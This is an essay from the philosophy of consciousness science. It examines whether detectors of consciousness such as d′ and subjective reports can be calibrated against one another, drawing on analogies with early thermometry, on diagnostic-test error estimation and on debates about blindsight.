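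*Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026) discusses signal strength, which is a plausible explanation for the agreement between two procedures. Signal strength is how easily a person can discriminate some feature of a stimulus. It differs from the physical strength of the stimulus, because someone who takes off her glasses or attends to something else gets a weaker signal from the same picture. A longer exposure usually strengthens the signal, which raises d′ and makes people more likely to say "seen". Reports and d′ could therefore agree at every duration simply because both depend on signal strength.

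In that paper, Michel criticizes a group of experiments that supposedly show that certain mental functions require consciousness. One of these functions is instrumental learning, in which a person or animal learns which actions bring rewards. Skora and colleagues found that people failed to learn when the experimenters masked or otherwise suppressed the cues, and concluded that such learning requires consciousness. So learning and reported seeing went together, as two good indicators of consciousness would. But Michel points out that instrumental learning also occurs in headless cockroaches and in the spinal cords of rats after surgeons have cut the connection to the brain. Monkeys with blindsight can also learn from cues in the blind part of the visual field. He argues that masking degraded the signal too much to support either learning or seeing.

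We can test for this common cause by holding signal strength constant and checking whether the procedures still agree. Persaud and colleagues did this with GY, a man with blindsight, by adjusting the stimuli until he discriminated equally well in the blind and intact parts of his visual field. His bets on his answers still tracked their accuracy less well in the blind part. Both his reports and his bets therefore distinguished the two conditions when d′ did not. Persaud and Cowey separately asked him to name a place where the target had *not* appeared. In the blind part he did worse than chance, and he got worse as the contrast increased. A stronger signal ought to have helped him, so signal strength alone cannot explain that result. These experiments are more informative than another comparison across durations, but they concern one patient, and researchers disagree about what people like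 GY experience.

In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), Schwitzgebel doubts that signal strength is a confound. He notes that Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau both defend the claim by pointing out that signal strength and consciousness can vary separately, as they do in blindsight. He replies that a thing can also vary separately from its own components. For example, people are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day, so their height changes while their bone length doesn't. But a researcher who wanted to know whether height helps at basketball would be foolish to hold bone length constant, since she would have to compare the same players in the morning and at night. This mistake, which statisticians call overcontrol, would remove most of the variation she wanted to study.

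According to Schwitzgebel, the main question is whether signal strength is a component of consciousness. On global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if it is widely available to processes such as verbal report, long-term memory and planning. If discriminating a stimulus is one of those processes, being able to discriminate it is part of being conscious of it. In that case, a researcher who matches performance across conditions removes part of what she wants to measure, and her argument would be circular if she used the results against the theory.

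Michel replied in the comments on the essay that global workspace theorists cannot hold that discrimination becomes possible only once information reaches the workspace, because this would rule out unconscious discrimination. They could say that the workspace improves discrimination, but differences that arise before the information gets there would still be a confound. Schwitzgebel was not convinced, because if early signal strength is a cause of consciousness, controlling for it might still remove a real effect, just as controlling for occupation would hide some of the effect of education on income.

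Michel and Lau also objected to the comparison with height. A centimetre or two is a tiny discrepancy, whereas some people with blindsight deny seeing targets that they identify correctly 80 to 90% of the time. That larger gap makes it more plausible that discrimination and experience depend on different mechanisms, but does not prove it, because a large component can also vary a good deal without the whole varying. Schwitzgebel conceded that Michel might be right and said only that the argument was incomplete.

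The two sides are closer on a weaker claim. Michel imagines experimenters making a stimulus "unconscious" by giving people glasses that blur their vision almost to blindness. Every visual ability would fail along with conscious seeing, but this wouldn't show that all of those abilities require consciousness. Schwitzgebel said he agreed with almost all of this. The same reasoning applies to calibration. When experimenters make a shape nearly impossible to see, d′ and reports will both collapse, and their joint collapse is poor evidence that d′ detects consciousness.

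How to interpret the agreement at intermediate durations depends on whether signal strength is part of consciousness. If it is, accurate procedures would agree in this way, and a researcher who dismissed the agreement would be discarding evidence. If signal strength is separate from consciousness, the agreement may show little more than that both procedures follow the signal. Agreement that remains when d′ is equal, such as that between GY's reports and his bets, is useful on either view.

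### Comparisons between report scales

Researchers have used agreement with performance to decide how to ask people about their experience. Sandberg and colleagues compared accuracy at the lowest rating and also calculated how closely ratings followed accuracy along the whole scale. Each volunteer completed 336 trials. When the shape was shown for an average duration, one step up the scale multiplied the odds of having named it correctly by 6.29 for the PAS, 3.82 for confidence ratings and 3.94 for bets. For someone with a 50% chance of being right, one step would raise that chance to 86%, 79% or 80%, respectively. The PAS differed significantly from the other two scales, which did not differ significantly from each other.

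These figures compare each scale with performance and do not show how often the scales agreed. A different group used each scale, so no trial has both a PAS rating and a bet. People using the PAS often chose the middle steps, whereas bettors mostly chose the lowest or highest amount. The analysis treated all steps as equal, so if a bettor jumped from 5 to 20 euros, it spread the gain in accuracy over three steps, which may have made each step look less informative than it was. Sandberg and colleagues advised caution because their model left more than half the variation in accuracy unexplained and individuals differed considerably.

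A measure that fits accuracy more closely is also not necessarily a better measure of consciousness. Dienes and Seth (2010), in *Measuring any conscious content versus measuring the relevant conscious content*, accepted that the PAS followed accuracy well, but pointed out that when people consciously see more of an event, they probably also pick up more of it unconsciously. Better accuracy after a glimpse could therefore come from what they picked up unconsciously, which is again the problem of a common cause.

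Dienes and Seth illustrate the point with an experiment by Perrig and Eckstein, who joined the top half of a written word to its own mirror image. The result looks like a row of odd symbols. It stayed on the screen for 750 milliseconds, so people saw it clearly and would presumably have given it the highest PAS rating. Most had no idea that it contained a word, yet it influenced how they later completed the beginnings of words, which suggests that they had read it unconsciously. A confidence rating about which word they had seen would have been low, and so a better guide to whether they had read it consciously. Dienes and Seth admit that confidence ratings can fail in the opposite direction, when someone consciously sees a useful detail, relies on it and still believes she is guessing. They think this is unlikely with simple shapes, because anyone who notices a straight edge knows that the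 shape is not a circle.

Later experiments support their view that it matters what people are asked about. Rausch (2016), in *Content, granularity, and type 2 sensitivity of subjective measures of visual consciousness*, found the reverse of the earlier result: confidence ratings predicted accuracy better than ratings of visual experience did. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016), in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, found that people judging the orientation of faint patterns were readier to report confidence than to report seeing. The results probably conflict because the PAS counts any glimpse as experience, while Rausch asked how clearly people had experienced the particular feature they had to judge, a stricter question that they are less ready to say yes to. The statistics may also have contributed. Rausch argues that logistic regression, the method behind the odds given above,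 is not ideal because ratings and accuracy often lack the straight-line relationship it assumes. He obtained the most consistent results with a version of meta-d′.

A narrower question is how many answers a scale should offer. In *A comparison between a visual analogue scale and a four point scale*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2014) showed people a cloud of dots, some moving in a common direction and the rest at random. According to the full account in Rausch's thesis, 20 people took part, and the proportion of dots moving together ranged from 1.6% to 50%. After two seconds, participants turned a clock hand to show the direction of motion. They then rated how clearly they had seen it, either by moving a marker along a continuous line or by choosing one of four labelled steps. Unlike the volunteers in the 2010 experiment, everyone used both scales, switching every 45 trials.

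Performance was almost identical with the two scales, with an average error of 55.6 degrees on the continuous scale and 56.3 on the four-point scale, where guessing would give 90. Higher ratings went with smaller errors on both, but the continuous scale predicted the errors slightly better, with a coefficient of −0.44 compared with −0.32. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the researchers divided the continuous line into four equal parts and treated each as a single answer. The advantage also depended on the longer time people took to answer on the continuous scale. Rausch and Zehetleitner concluded that people can judge their own performance about equally well with either scale, and that the continuous one records more detail.

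Participants in the experiment used a joystick for the continuous scale and a keyboard for the other, so the scales differed in more than the number of possible answers. The experiment also had only 20 participants, so a difference that was not statistically significant could still be real.

The similarity between the scales also provides almost no support for the accuracy of either. The same people answered the same question about the same dots, so someone who was too strict on one scale would probably have been too strict on the other. In Hacking's terms, this is like taking two photographs with one microscope. But because the scales had so much in common, the experiment could test whether offering only four answers distorts people's reports, and it found little sign of distortion.

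## Calibrating against an imperfect reference, and whether the result adds anything

Goldman demanded that a variable be an accurate measure of consciousness before anyone uses it to check reports. Michel thinks this demand is the mistake behind the arbitrariness objection. If calibration always required an already accurate procedure, nobody could have calibrated the first one, and anyone who had an accurate procedure would hardly need another.

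Some arithmetic with invented numbers supports him. Suppose a reference procedure is right on 95% of trials, and a second procedure gives the same outcome as the reference on 90% of trials. The second procedure can be wrong because it disagrees with the reference when the reference is right, which happens on at most 10% of trials, or because it agrees with the reference when the reference is wrong, which happens on at most 5%. It is therefore right on at least 85% of trials. If the reference were right on only 80%, the second procedure would still be right on at least 70%. A fallible reference still guarantees some accuracy, though less than a perfect one would, provided that researchers have some idea how good the reference is on the trials in question.

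### Thermoscopes and sensations of heat

Michel's model is the early history of temperature measurement, which he takes from the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer, contains a fluid that expands with heat. It can show that one thing is warmer than another, but it has no numerical scale. The scientists who first used thermoscopes had no better instrument to check them against, so they compared them with how hot or cold things felt. They knew that these sensations could mislead, but they had no reason to think that sensations were wrong most of the time. Agreement with sensation in ordinary cases therefore gave them some reason to trust thermoscopes.

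*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, quotes his description of this attitude as "respect for sensation as a prior standard". The new standard has to agree well enough with the old one, but the old one's authority is not unconditional, and the new one may contradict it.

To show that thermoscopes were better than sensations, scientists needed cases where sensations were wrong. In the standard example, someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in cold water, then moves both to a bucket of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but it cannot be both. Michel appeals here to the Principle of Single Value, which the NYU notes define as the claim that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. According to the same notes, Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify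 this principle, and that people accept it because they could not regard anything that violated it as real. Chang also allows that such principles might turn out to be false.

A thermoscope gives the same indication anywhere in the lukewarm bucket. So thermoscopes were as accurate as sensations where scientists had reason to trust sensations, and more accurate where they had reason to doubt them. Scientists had first trusted thermoscopes because their indications agreed with sensations, and could now use thermoscopes to correct sensations.

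Scientists then used thermoscopes to look for events that always happen at the same temperature and could therefore anchor a numerical scale. Around 1727, one of John Fowler's anchors was still the hottest water that a motionless hand could endure. Boiling water was better, but its temperature varied more than people had assumed. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100°C in a metal vessel and at about 101.2°C in a glass one, and scientists eventually adopted the temperature of the steam instead. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. His most everyday example, as NYU reports it, is a pair of scratched glasses that let him see their own scratches.

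### Squirrels and eye blinks

Michel argues that d′ can do for consciousness detection procedures what sensations did for thermoscopes. He imagines an absurdly easy task in which a large picture of a squirrel appears in the middle of a blank screen for three seconds, every five seconds or so, and the volunteer presses a button when she sees it. Michel sees no good reason to deny that d′ is a good indication of consciousness in this task. It is certainly a better one than how often she blinked or how fast her fingernails grow.

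Unlike blinks and fingernails, d′ is connected to a principle that most people find plausible. Michel's Basic Principle 1 holds that the better someone sees a stimulus, the more likely she is to be conscious of it. Seeing better here means that her perceptual system extracts more meaningful information in a form she can use, which d′ roughly measures. The principle gives Type-1-based procedures a small degree of epistemic standing, meaning that researchers have some justification for believing their outcomes, at least in a limited range of cases.

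If the volunteer's reports follow her d′ closely, they conform to Basic Principle 1 about as well as d′ does. If the reports are unrelated to d′, researchers have a reason to distrust them, because trusting them would mean accepting a case where seeing better does not make consciousness more likely. According to Michel, it is therefore not arbitrary to prefer report procedures that follow d′.

However, a procedure can easily gain credibility this way. A clock that recorded how long each shape stayed on the screen would also follow d′ closely in a masking experiment, but nobody would call it a detector of consciousness. Its readings would stop following d′ as soon as the volunteer shut her eyes. The range of cases therefore matters, because agreement with d′ can make a procedure credible under the conditions where researchers compared the two without making it credible under others.

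### The idleness objection

Suppose that Michel is right so far, and that researchers can come to trust reports because they agree with d′. Researchers could then skip the reports and just use d′. Irvine made this point in 2019. She observed that scientists tend to ignore reports that conflict with other evidence, treat them as mistakes or look for something that explains them away. Reports that agree with the other evidence add little, because scientists would have discounted them if they had disagreed. Either way, the reports do little to justify a claim about consciousness, and they cannot settle the disputes that made people want them.

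Others had treated reports this way before Irvine. She pointed to a 2010 proposal by Tim Bayne and Spener to trust an introspective report only when a matching judgement about the world supports it. Under it, "it looks like a red ball" should be believed if the person can also correctly judge that there is a red ball. She also cited Sandberg and colleagues, who acknowledged a tacit assumption that objective measures should take priority.

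A matching report can justify more confidence in the reference, but only if a mismatch would have justified less. In the earlier example of two independent procedures, each right on 80% of trials, a match raised the probability that the reference is right from 0.80 to 0.94. A mismatch should lower it to 0.50, because either procedure is equally likely to be wrong. The procedures match on 68% of trials and conflict on 32%, so a researcher who updates correctly in both cases has an average confidence of 0.80, which is how often the reference is right. If she raises her confidence to 0.94 after a match but leaves it at 0.80 after a mismatch, her average confidence is about 0.90. The reference is still right only 80% of the time, so she has become overconfident without learning anything.

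Irvine's objection therefore holds against anyone who trusts reports only when they match the reference, because a report can't support the reference unless it could also have counted against it. To answer the objection, researchers need cases in which they would believe the reports over the reference.

### Reports where d′ fails

Michel finds such cases with Basic Principle 2, which holds that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Like the first principle, it allows for exceptions and gives only a small degree of standing. But it conflicts with Type-1-based procedures in blindsight. If the patients consciously saw the targets, they could probably tell, so Michel thinks researchers have some reason to believe that d′ is misleading about these patients.

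This argument parallels the one about thermoscopes. If a report procedure is as accurate as d′ in the cases where researchers have reason to trust d′, and also conforms to Basic Principle 2 where d′ does not, then it is probably more accurate than d′ overall, and researchers have a reason to use it. Researchers first trusted the reports because they agreed with d′, but the reports still add something, because researchers can now use them to correct d′.

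Whether the reports are more accurate than the reference can depend on the cases where the two disagree. Suppose that 80 out of 100 cases are ordinary, and both procedures are right on 95% of them. The other 20 are hard, and the reference is right on only 40% of those. If the reports are right on 80% of the hard cases, they are right on 92% of all cases, compared with 84% for the reference. If they are right on only 20% of the hard cases, their overall accuracy is 80%.

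| Procedure (invented numbers) | Right in 80 ordinary cases | Right in 20 hard cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 76 | 8 | 84% |
| Reports, if good in hard cases | 76 | 16 | 92% |
| Reports, if poor in hard cases | 76 | 4 | 80% |

Replacing the reference with the reports either raises accuracy by eight points or lowers it by four. The results for the 80 ordinary cases are the same in both situations, so the researcher cannot use agreement on those cases to tell which situation applies.

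Agreement in the hard cases could even mislead her. If the errors are independent, the good reports match the reference on 44% of the hard cases and the poor ones on 56%. The poor reports agree more because both they and the reference are usually wrong there. A researcher who chose between two report procedures by their overall agreement with the reference would pick the worse one.

Basic Principle 2 is supposed to fill this gap, but it is not obvious that it can. The poor reports are right in 80% of all cases, so people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, even if the reports fail badly in the hard cases. But the researcher needs the principle to hold in the hard cases, where reports in this example have to be right more than 40% of the time to improve on the reference.

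Michel could say that a principle that holds in general should be presumed to hold in a new case until someone finds a reason to doubt it. That is sensible when nothing else is known about the case. But in a hard case, researchers already know that two procedures that normally agree now disagree, and that brain damage or an unusual stimulus may have affected either one. Patients with damage to the visual cortex, for example, are not a random sample of people who can usually tell what they see.

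### Running the argument in reverse

Michel starts with d′ and ends with reports. Someone with the opposite sympathies could start with reports, using the same two principles.

Basic Principle 2 gives researchers a slight reason to trust reports. Because d′ agrees with reports in ordinary cases, they have the same reason to trust d′. Suppose they then test a blindsight patient, who identifies targets well but says that she sees nothing. By Basic Principle 1, someone who extracts so much usable information from a stimulus is more likely to be conscious of it than someone who extracts none, so researchers have some reason to think that her reports are misleading. It seems to follow that researchers should prefer d′, since it is as accurate as reports in ordinary cases and probably more accurate in this one.

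A defender of Michel might answer that Basic Principle 2 is more specific, because it applies directly to a person who says she saw nothing. Basic Principle 1 is only comparative and doesn't specify how well someone must see before she is likely to be conscious of what she sees. This is a fair point, but if Basic Principle 1 is too vague to classify a blindsight patient as conscious, it is also too vague to classify anyone else, and Michel can use d′ only to rank people or conditions. Even the ranking can conflict with reports, as it did when GY's d′ was the same in both parts of his visual field but his reports differed. Both principles hold only for the most part, and we can't tell from them which one has its exception here.

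The thermoscope argument does not run in reverse, because in the bucket case sensations of heat contradict each other. As Mckilliam points out, the judgement of one hand is defeated by the judgement of the other, together with the knowledge that water in a bucket usually has a uniform temperature. The thermoscope's reading is not needed to show that something is wrong. The thermoscope could also have failed the same test, by giving different indications at the same spot depending on where it had been before, but it didn't.

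Nothing similar happens in blindsight. The patients consistently deny seeing the targets, and their d′ involves no internal contradiction either. Each procedure conflicts only with the principle that favours the other. Conforming to the principle that people can tell what they experience is also hardly a test of the reports, because a procedure based on reports will conform to it almost whatever people say.

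Mckilliam concludes that the Principle of Single Value is of little help in the disputed cases. If a volunteer reported both seeing and not seeing a shape on the same trial, the principle would imply that something had gone wrong. But it cannot settle disagreements between trials or between people, because the experiences may have differed.

Irvine's deeper doubt about the principle is whether a property of an experience always has exactly one value. Someone who pictures a house may be unable to say how many windows it has. She may be failing to notice a detail of her image, or the image may have no definite number of windows. If the number is indefinite, two different answers from her do not show that her introspection is faulty. Irvine adds that researchers deciding whether the principle holds in such a case tend to rely on evidence other than reports, which makes it harder to see what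 the reports contribute. Irvine's example concerns imagined things, though, and is less of a threat to most masking experiments, which test only whether a person saw a shape at all. Even that question may have no definite answer if the experience is faint or fleeting.

### Does choosing a reference take a side?

Irvine's other main objection, which extends her point about training, is that researchers take a side in the theory of consciousness whenever they choose a reference. Some theories and measures imply that a certain kind of feedback activity in the brain always accompanies conscious experience, or that everyone who has an experience is also aware of herself as having it. Others imply the opposite. If researchers calibrate reports against feedback activity or d′, they can't then use those reports to decide whether that reference is a mark of consciousness. Irvine argues that by the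 time researchers know enough about when people are conscious to validate the reports, they will already have the answers they wanted from them.

Early thermometry faced a similar problem. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between their fixed points, and nobody could check them against the true temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. When his calculation gave 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation relied on one side of a dispute about heat, because it assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. According to NYU, John Dalton's theory implied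 that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree in the same situation. This follows from the Principle of Single Value and requires no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed the test, because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of a particular crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340°C. Regnault's air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of a little air in some thin tubes. Although Regnault had discredited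 mercury thermometers, Chang defends this use of them, partly because the tubes held so little air that an error there could hardly affect the result.

Consciousness researchers can use Regnault's test by repeating a procedure with the same shapes and durations but different fines for false alarms. Raw reports do badly on this test, while d′ and report procedures that correct for the response criterion should do better. The test assumes that the fines don't change experience, which most theories of consciousness could accept.

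Regnault's method can eliminate a type of instrument, but it provides no way to choose between types that are each self-consistent but disagree with each other. Blindsight presents this difficulty, since patients' reports and their performance are each fairly stable but conflict. A steady d′ also shows only that d′ measures something consistently, and what it measures might not be consciousness.

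Irvine's charge therefore has less force against using d′ as a reference for the 80 ordinary cases. Theorists who disagree about feedback activity can agree that a volunteer consciously sees a large squirrel shown for three seconds, and that she is more likely to see a shape consciously when she can tell what it is. Researchers commit themselves to little when they use such cases to reject hopeless procedures. They commit themselves to more when they decide where d′ stops being a good guide, because the theories differ over the other 20 cases. Michel places that boundary before blindsight, but a theorist who thinks that blindsight patients have faint experiences would place it elsewhere.

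### Possible, underway, but not achieved

Michel argues that consciousness detection procedures can be calibrated by agreement, and that consciousness is not so special that comparing procedures for detecting it must be pointless. He does not say that anyone has successfully calibrated one this way. His argument assumes that researchers can find report procedures that are as accurate as d′ in ordinary cases.

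A sceptic could grant all this but say that too many things distort reports for calibration ever to succeed in practice. Michel replies that most measuring procedures face similar complications. The scientists who compared thermometers had to find out whether the kind of glass mattered, which gas was best, and whether alcohol from old Languedoc wine worked better than brandy. They answered most of these questions by long and tedious comparison. The sceptic therefore has to show that something about consciousness, and not just the number of complications, makes calibration impossible.

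The reply assigns the burden of proof correctly, but the sceptic is not worried only about the number of complications. Regnault could detect the effect of different glass because he knew that two thermometers in the same bath should agree. But when two report procedures disagree, researchers often do not know whether the experiences being reported were the same.

Michel also cites the progress researchers have already made in developing report procedures that control for conservative response criteria or reduce their effect statistically. He considers calibration well underway, and mentions Rausch and Zehetleitner's comparison of a continuous scale with a four-point scale. However, that experiment revealed more about the format of the scales than about their accuracy.

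### Estimating error rates without an accurate reference

Doctors often have only an imperfect reference. Walter and Irwig mention a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard, meaning a reference good enough to treat as the truth. They warn against treating one fallible method as free of error, for example by assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this distorts the error rates of anything researchers compare with it.

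*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a way to estimate the error rates of both tests at once. Researchers give both tests to the same people in two populations with different rates of the disease. They don't need to know who is ill.

The method has six unknowns, which are the proportion of people who are ill in each of the two populations and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests. In medicine, unlike in signal detection theory, sensitivity is the proportion of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of healthy people who test negative. Each population yields four counts, which are the numbers of people positive on both tests, on test A only, on test B only and on neither. These four must add up to the number of people tested, so only three are independent. Two populations therefore provide six independent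 counts for the six unknowns.

Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers test 1,000 people in each of two towns.

| Invented counts | Positive on both | A only | B only | Negative on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 142 | 198 | 78 | 582 |
| Town 2 | 386 | 234 | 74 | 306 |

The example assumes that 20% of people are ill in Town 1 and 60% in Town 2. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and test B has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If the tests' errors are independent, the proportion of people who are positive on both is

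(proportion ill × sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B) + (proportion healthy × false-positive rate of A × false-positive rate of B)

In Town 1 that is (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.142, or 142 people. Similar equations give the other counts. Researchers who have only the counts look for the values that make those counts most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

A researcher who treated test A as the truth would underestimate test B's sensitivity, which is really 70%. In Town 1, test B is positive for 142 of the 340 people who are positive on test A, so she would estimate its sensitivity at 42%. In Town 2 she would estimate 62%. Similarly, a good report procedure can look poor, and can look different from one experiment to the next, if researchers treat every departure from d′ as the reporter's error.

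Hui and Walter assume that the two populations have different rates of disease, and that the tests' errors are independent of each other among ill people and also among healthy people. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) adds the assumption that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population.

Even if all of this holds, two sets of values fit the counts in the table exactly. One is the set used to produce the counts. The other exchanges "ill" and "healthy", so that 80% of people are ill in Town 1 and 40% in Town 2, test A has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1, and test B has a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.3. Both tests do worse than chance in this second set. The counts can't show which set is right, so researchers have to assume that the tests do better than chance, meaning that ill people are more likely to test positive than healthy people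 are.

That assumption is far weaker than the one Goldman thought necessary. It requires only that a positive result be some evidence of the condition, and Michel's two principles, if true, imply roughly this for d′ and for reports. If the method's assumptions hold, researchers can use it to learn how accurate two procedures are without already having an accurate one.

The method's other assumptions are harder to satisfy in research on consciousness. Two durations could replace the two towns, since volunteers are presumably conscious of more shapes at the longer one. A d′ cannot be calculated from a single trial, so researchers would have to classify blocks of trials. But Ben probably fails to report a larger share of his faint experiences than of his clear ones, and he has more faint ones at the short duration, so his reports would not be equally sensitive at both durations. The two procedures'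 errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a weak signal makes Ben more likely both to fail to discriminate the shape and to fail to report it. The method would count many of these shared misses as correct agreement, and would tend to overestimate the accuracy of both procedures.

More data can help researchers check whether the assumptions fit. Hui and Walter note that their approach extends to several tests and several populations. A third duration would add three independent counts but only one unknown, leaving spare counts for the check. Varying the targets would not help in the same way with blindsight. Whether the patients are ever conscious of targets in the blind part of the visual field is the point in dispute, and if they never are, varying the targets does not produce two populations with different rates of consciousness.

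The calculation also cannot identify the condition that the tests detect. It assumes that the pattern of results is explained by whether each person has some hidden condition, and researchers decide what to call that condition. If two tests for an infection both respond to antibodies that remain after recovery, the method may rate them as excellent even though they detect whether someone has ever had the infection, rather than whether they have it now. Likewise, if reports and d′ both respond when the signal passes a certain strength, the method will estimate how well they detect a strong signal, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

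## Deciding which procedure to believe when they disagree

In blindsight, reports conflict with d′, though each measure is internally consistent. Many researchers propose to handle such conflicts by triangulation, which means comparing reports with behaviour and brain activity. Irvine complained in 2019 that this advice includes no rule for what to do when these measures disagree. For example, Ana might be able to tell squares from diamonds and show the brain response that usually accompanies seeing. If she also says "seen", a researcher can believe all three measures. If she says "not seen", the researcher knows that the measures disagree but not which to believe.

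Researchers cannot set aside the cases where procedures disagree, because, as Mckilliam points out, many of the central disputes are about those cases. In some memory experiments, for example, people say they clearly saw every item in an array but can recall only some. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that people consciously see more than they can hold on to and use, while Sid Kouider and colleagues conclude that people are wrong about how much they saw.

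### Two witnesses who contradict each other

Mckilliam borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock to explain when taking a side would be arbitrary. Smith and Jones, two friends you consider equally reliable, disagree about whether it is raining. If you have no other evidence, you should believe neither. Pollock calls this collective defeat, because each statement cancels the support the other would have provided. If reports and d′ are equally good evidence of consciousness, researchers should likewise suspend judgement about blindsight.

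Suspending judgement is no longer right if Smith has been outside and Jones has only read the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Smith is right 95% of the time and Jones 70%, that their errors are independent, and that rain was as likely as not to begin with. If Smith says it is raining and Jones says it isn't, the probability of rain is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89

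Believing Smith is reasonable here because we have a reason to rank the two witnesses that doesn't depend on today's weather.

Anton syndrome is one such case in consciousness research. People with the syndrome have damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain and very poor sight, but they deny that anything is wrong and invent details of the scene in front of them. Their reports conflict with their performance, yet everyone agrees that the patients are mistaken.

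A patient who describes a window where there is a wall is wrong about the room and about her eyesight, but she might still be having some visual experience, such as a vivid mental image that she takes for sight. Anyone can check her claim to see the room, and the evidence refutes it. That evidence does not establish that she experiences nothing visual.

The example also doesn't supply a general rule. If researchers always rejected reports that claim more than the person can do, they would reach the accepted verdict on Anton syndrome, but they would also decide the memory dispute against Block without further investigation. The rule would not apply to blindsight, because blindsight patients claim less than they can do.

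### Whether blindsight is faint conscious vision

GY, the patient who bet on his answers in the experiment described earlier, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he lost all his vision to the right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet under some conditions he can almost always tell which way a target on that side is moving.

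The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that patients like GY consciously see the targets. Their vision is so poor and so unlike ordinary vision that they adopt a very conservative response criterion and deny seeing anything. On this view GY resembles Ben, except that he is much stricter. Signal detection theorists measure strictness with

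c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A neutral observer such as Ana has a c of 0, and a conservative one has a c above 0, such as Ben's c of 1. Phillips cites experiments by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey in which GY had a c of about 2 when he had to say whether a target was present. A hypothetical observer with Ben's d′ of 2 and GY's c would answer "seen" to only 16% of the shapes.

When Azzopardi and Cowey instead showed GY two intervals and asked which one contained the target, his response bias (c) was close to 0. In this task an observer can choose the interval with the stronger signal without deciding whether either signal is strong enough to count as seeing. GY could therefore choose correctly while denying that he saw a target in either interval.

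The best-known objection to this account comes from experiments that match performance on the two sides, such as the one by Persaud and colleagues described earlier. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (Michel and Lau, 2021) recounts that GY still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. This suggests that GY lacks something on the blind side besides the ability to discriminate, namely consciousness.

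Phillips replies that people can perform equally well on the basis of different experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. People's experiences may also affect how readily they say they saw something. In a masking experiment by Lau and Richard Passingham, people were equally accurate whether the mask followed the target after 33 or 104 milliseconds, but they reported seeing the target less often at 33. Lau and Passingham took this to be a difference in consciousness. Phillips prefers an explanation by Jannati and Di Lollo, who noted that at 33 milliseconds the target and mask fuse into one figure. Viewers can work out from the fused figure what the target was, but they are reluctant to say that they saw it.

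Michel and Lau answer that GY was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side as on the sighted side. General caution, tiredness or a dislike of losing money therefore cannot explain why he reported awareness so rarely on the blind side. He would have to be stricter about reporting awareness but not about betting, and only on that side. Michel and Lau cite evidence that ordinary observers are not very good at keeping different criteria for different locations. They also think it ad hoc to suppose that GY has experiences he doesn't acknowledge just to account for the difference in his reports.

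The bets rule out general caution, but they don't entirely rule out Phillips's explanation. GY might have known that his guesses on the blind side were usually right, and bet accordingly, while applying a strict standard to the word "aware". Phillips has more difficulty explaining why the bets followed GY's accuracy less closely on the blind side. If a faint experience guided his answers, a clearer one should have led to both a better answer and a higher bet. Phillips suggested that GY may have bet cautiously or used a poor strategy. Michel and Lau reply that he placed high bets equally often on both sides. They add that people can learn to use very unusual experiences with practice, yet GY still couldn't tell his good answers from his bad ones after years of living with the condition and taking part in experiments.

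Phillips has a better reply to the experiment in which GY had to name a place where the target had not appeared. With a high-contrast target on the blind side, GY chose its actual location on 62% of trials when told to avoid it and 64% when told to pick it. Persaud and Cowey argued that he would have avoided the target if he had been conscious of it. Phillips replies that GY may have followed his usual hunch unless he would have said that he saw the target. That criterion is so strict that he would hardly ever have reversed his answer. His errors therefore show that he had information about the target, but not whether he experienced it.

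### An unstable criterion

GY's results with stationary targets have divided the two sides further. Signal detection theory predicts how well someone should choose between two intervals from how well they answer "present" or "absent". GY's results with moving targets fitted the prediction. With stationary targets, he chose between intervals better than predicted, which suggested that he could use unconscious information for that task but not to detect a single target.

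Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion might have drifted from trial to trial. An observer who is strict on one trial and lenient on the next answers less consistently, so the measured d′ is too low. Suppose, for illustration, that the true d′ is 2 and that the evidence and the criterion each vary with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined standard deviation is √2, so the measured d′ falls to 2 / √2, or about 1.41. The drift does not affect a choice between two intervals, because that choice does not require a criterion.

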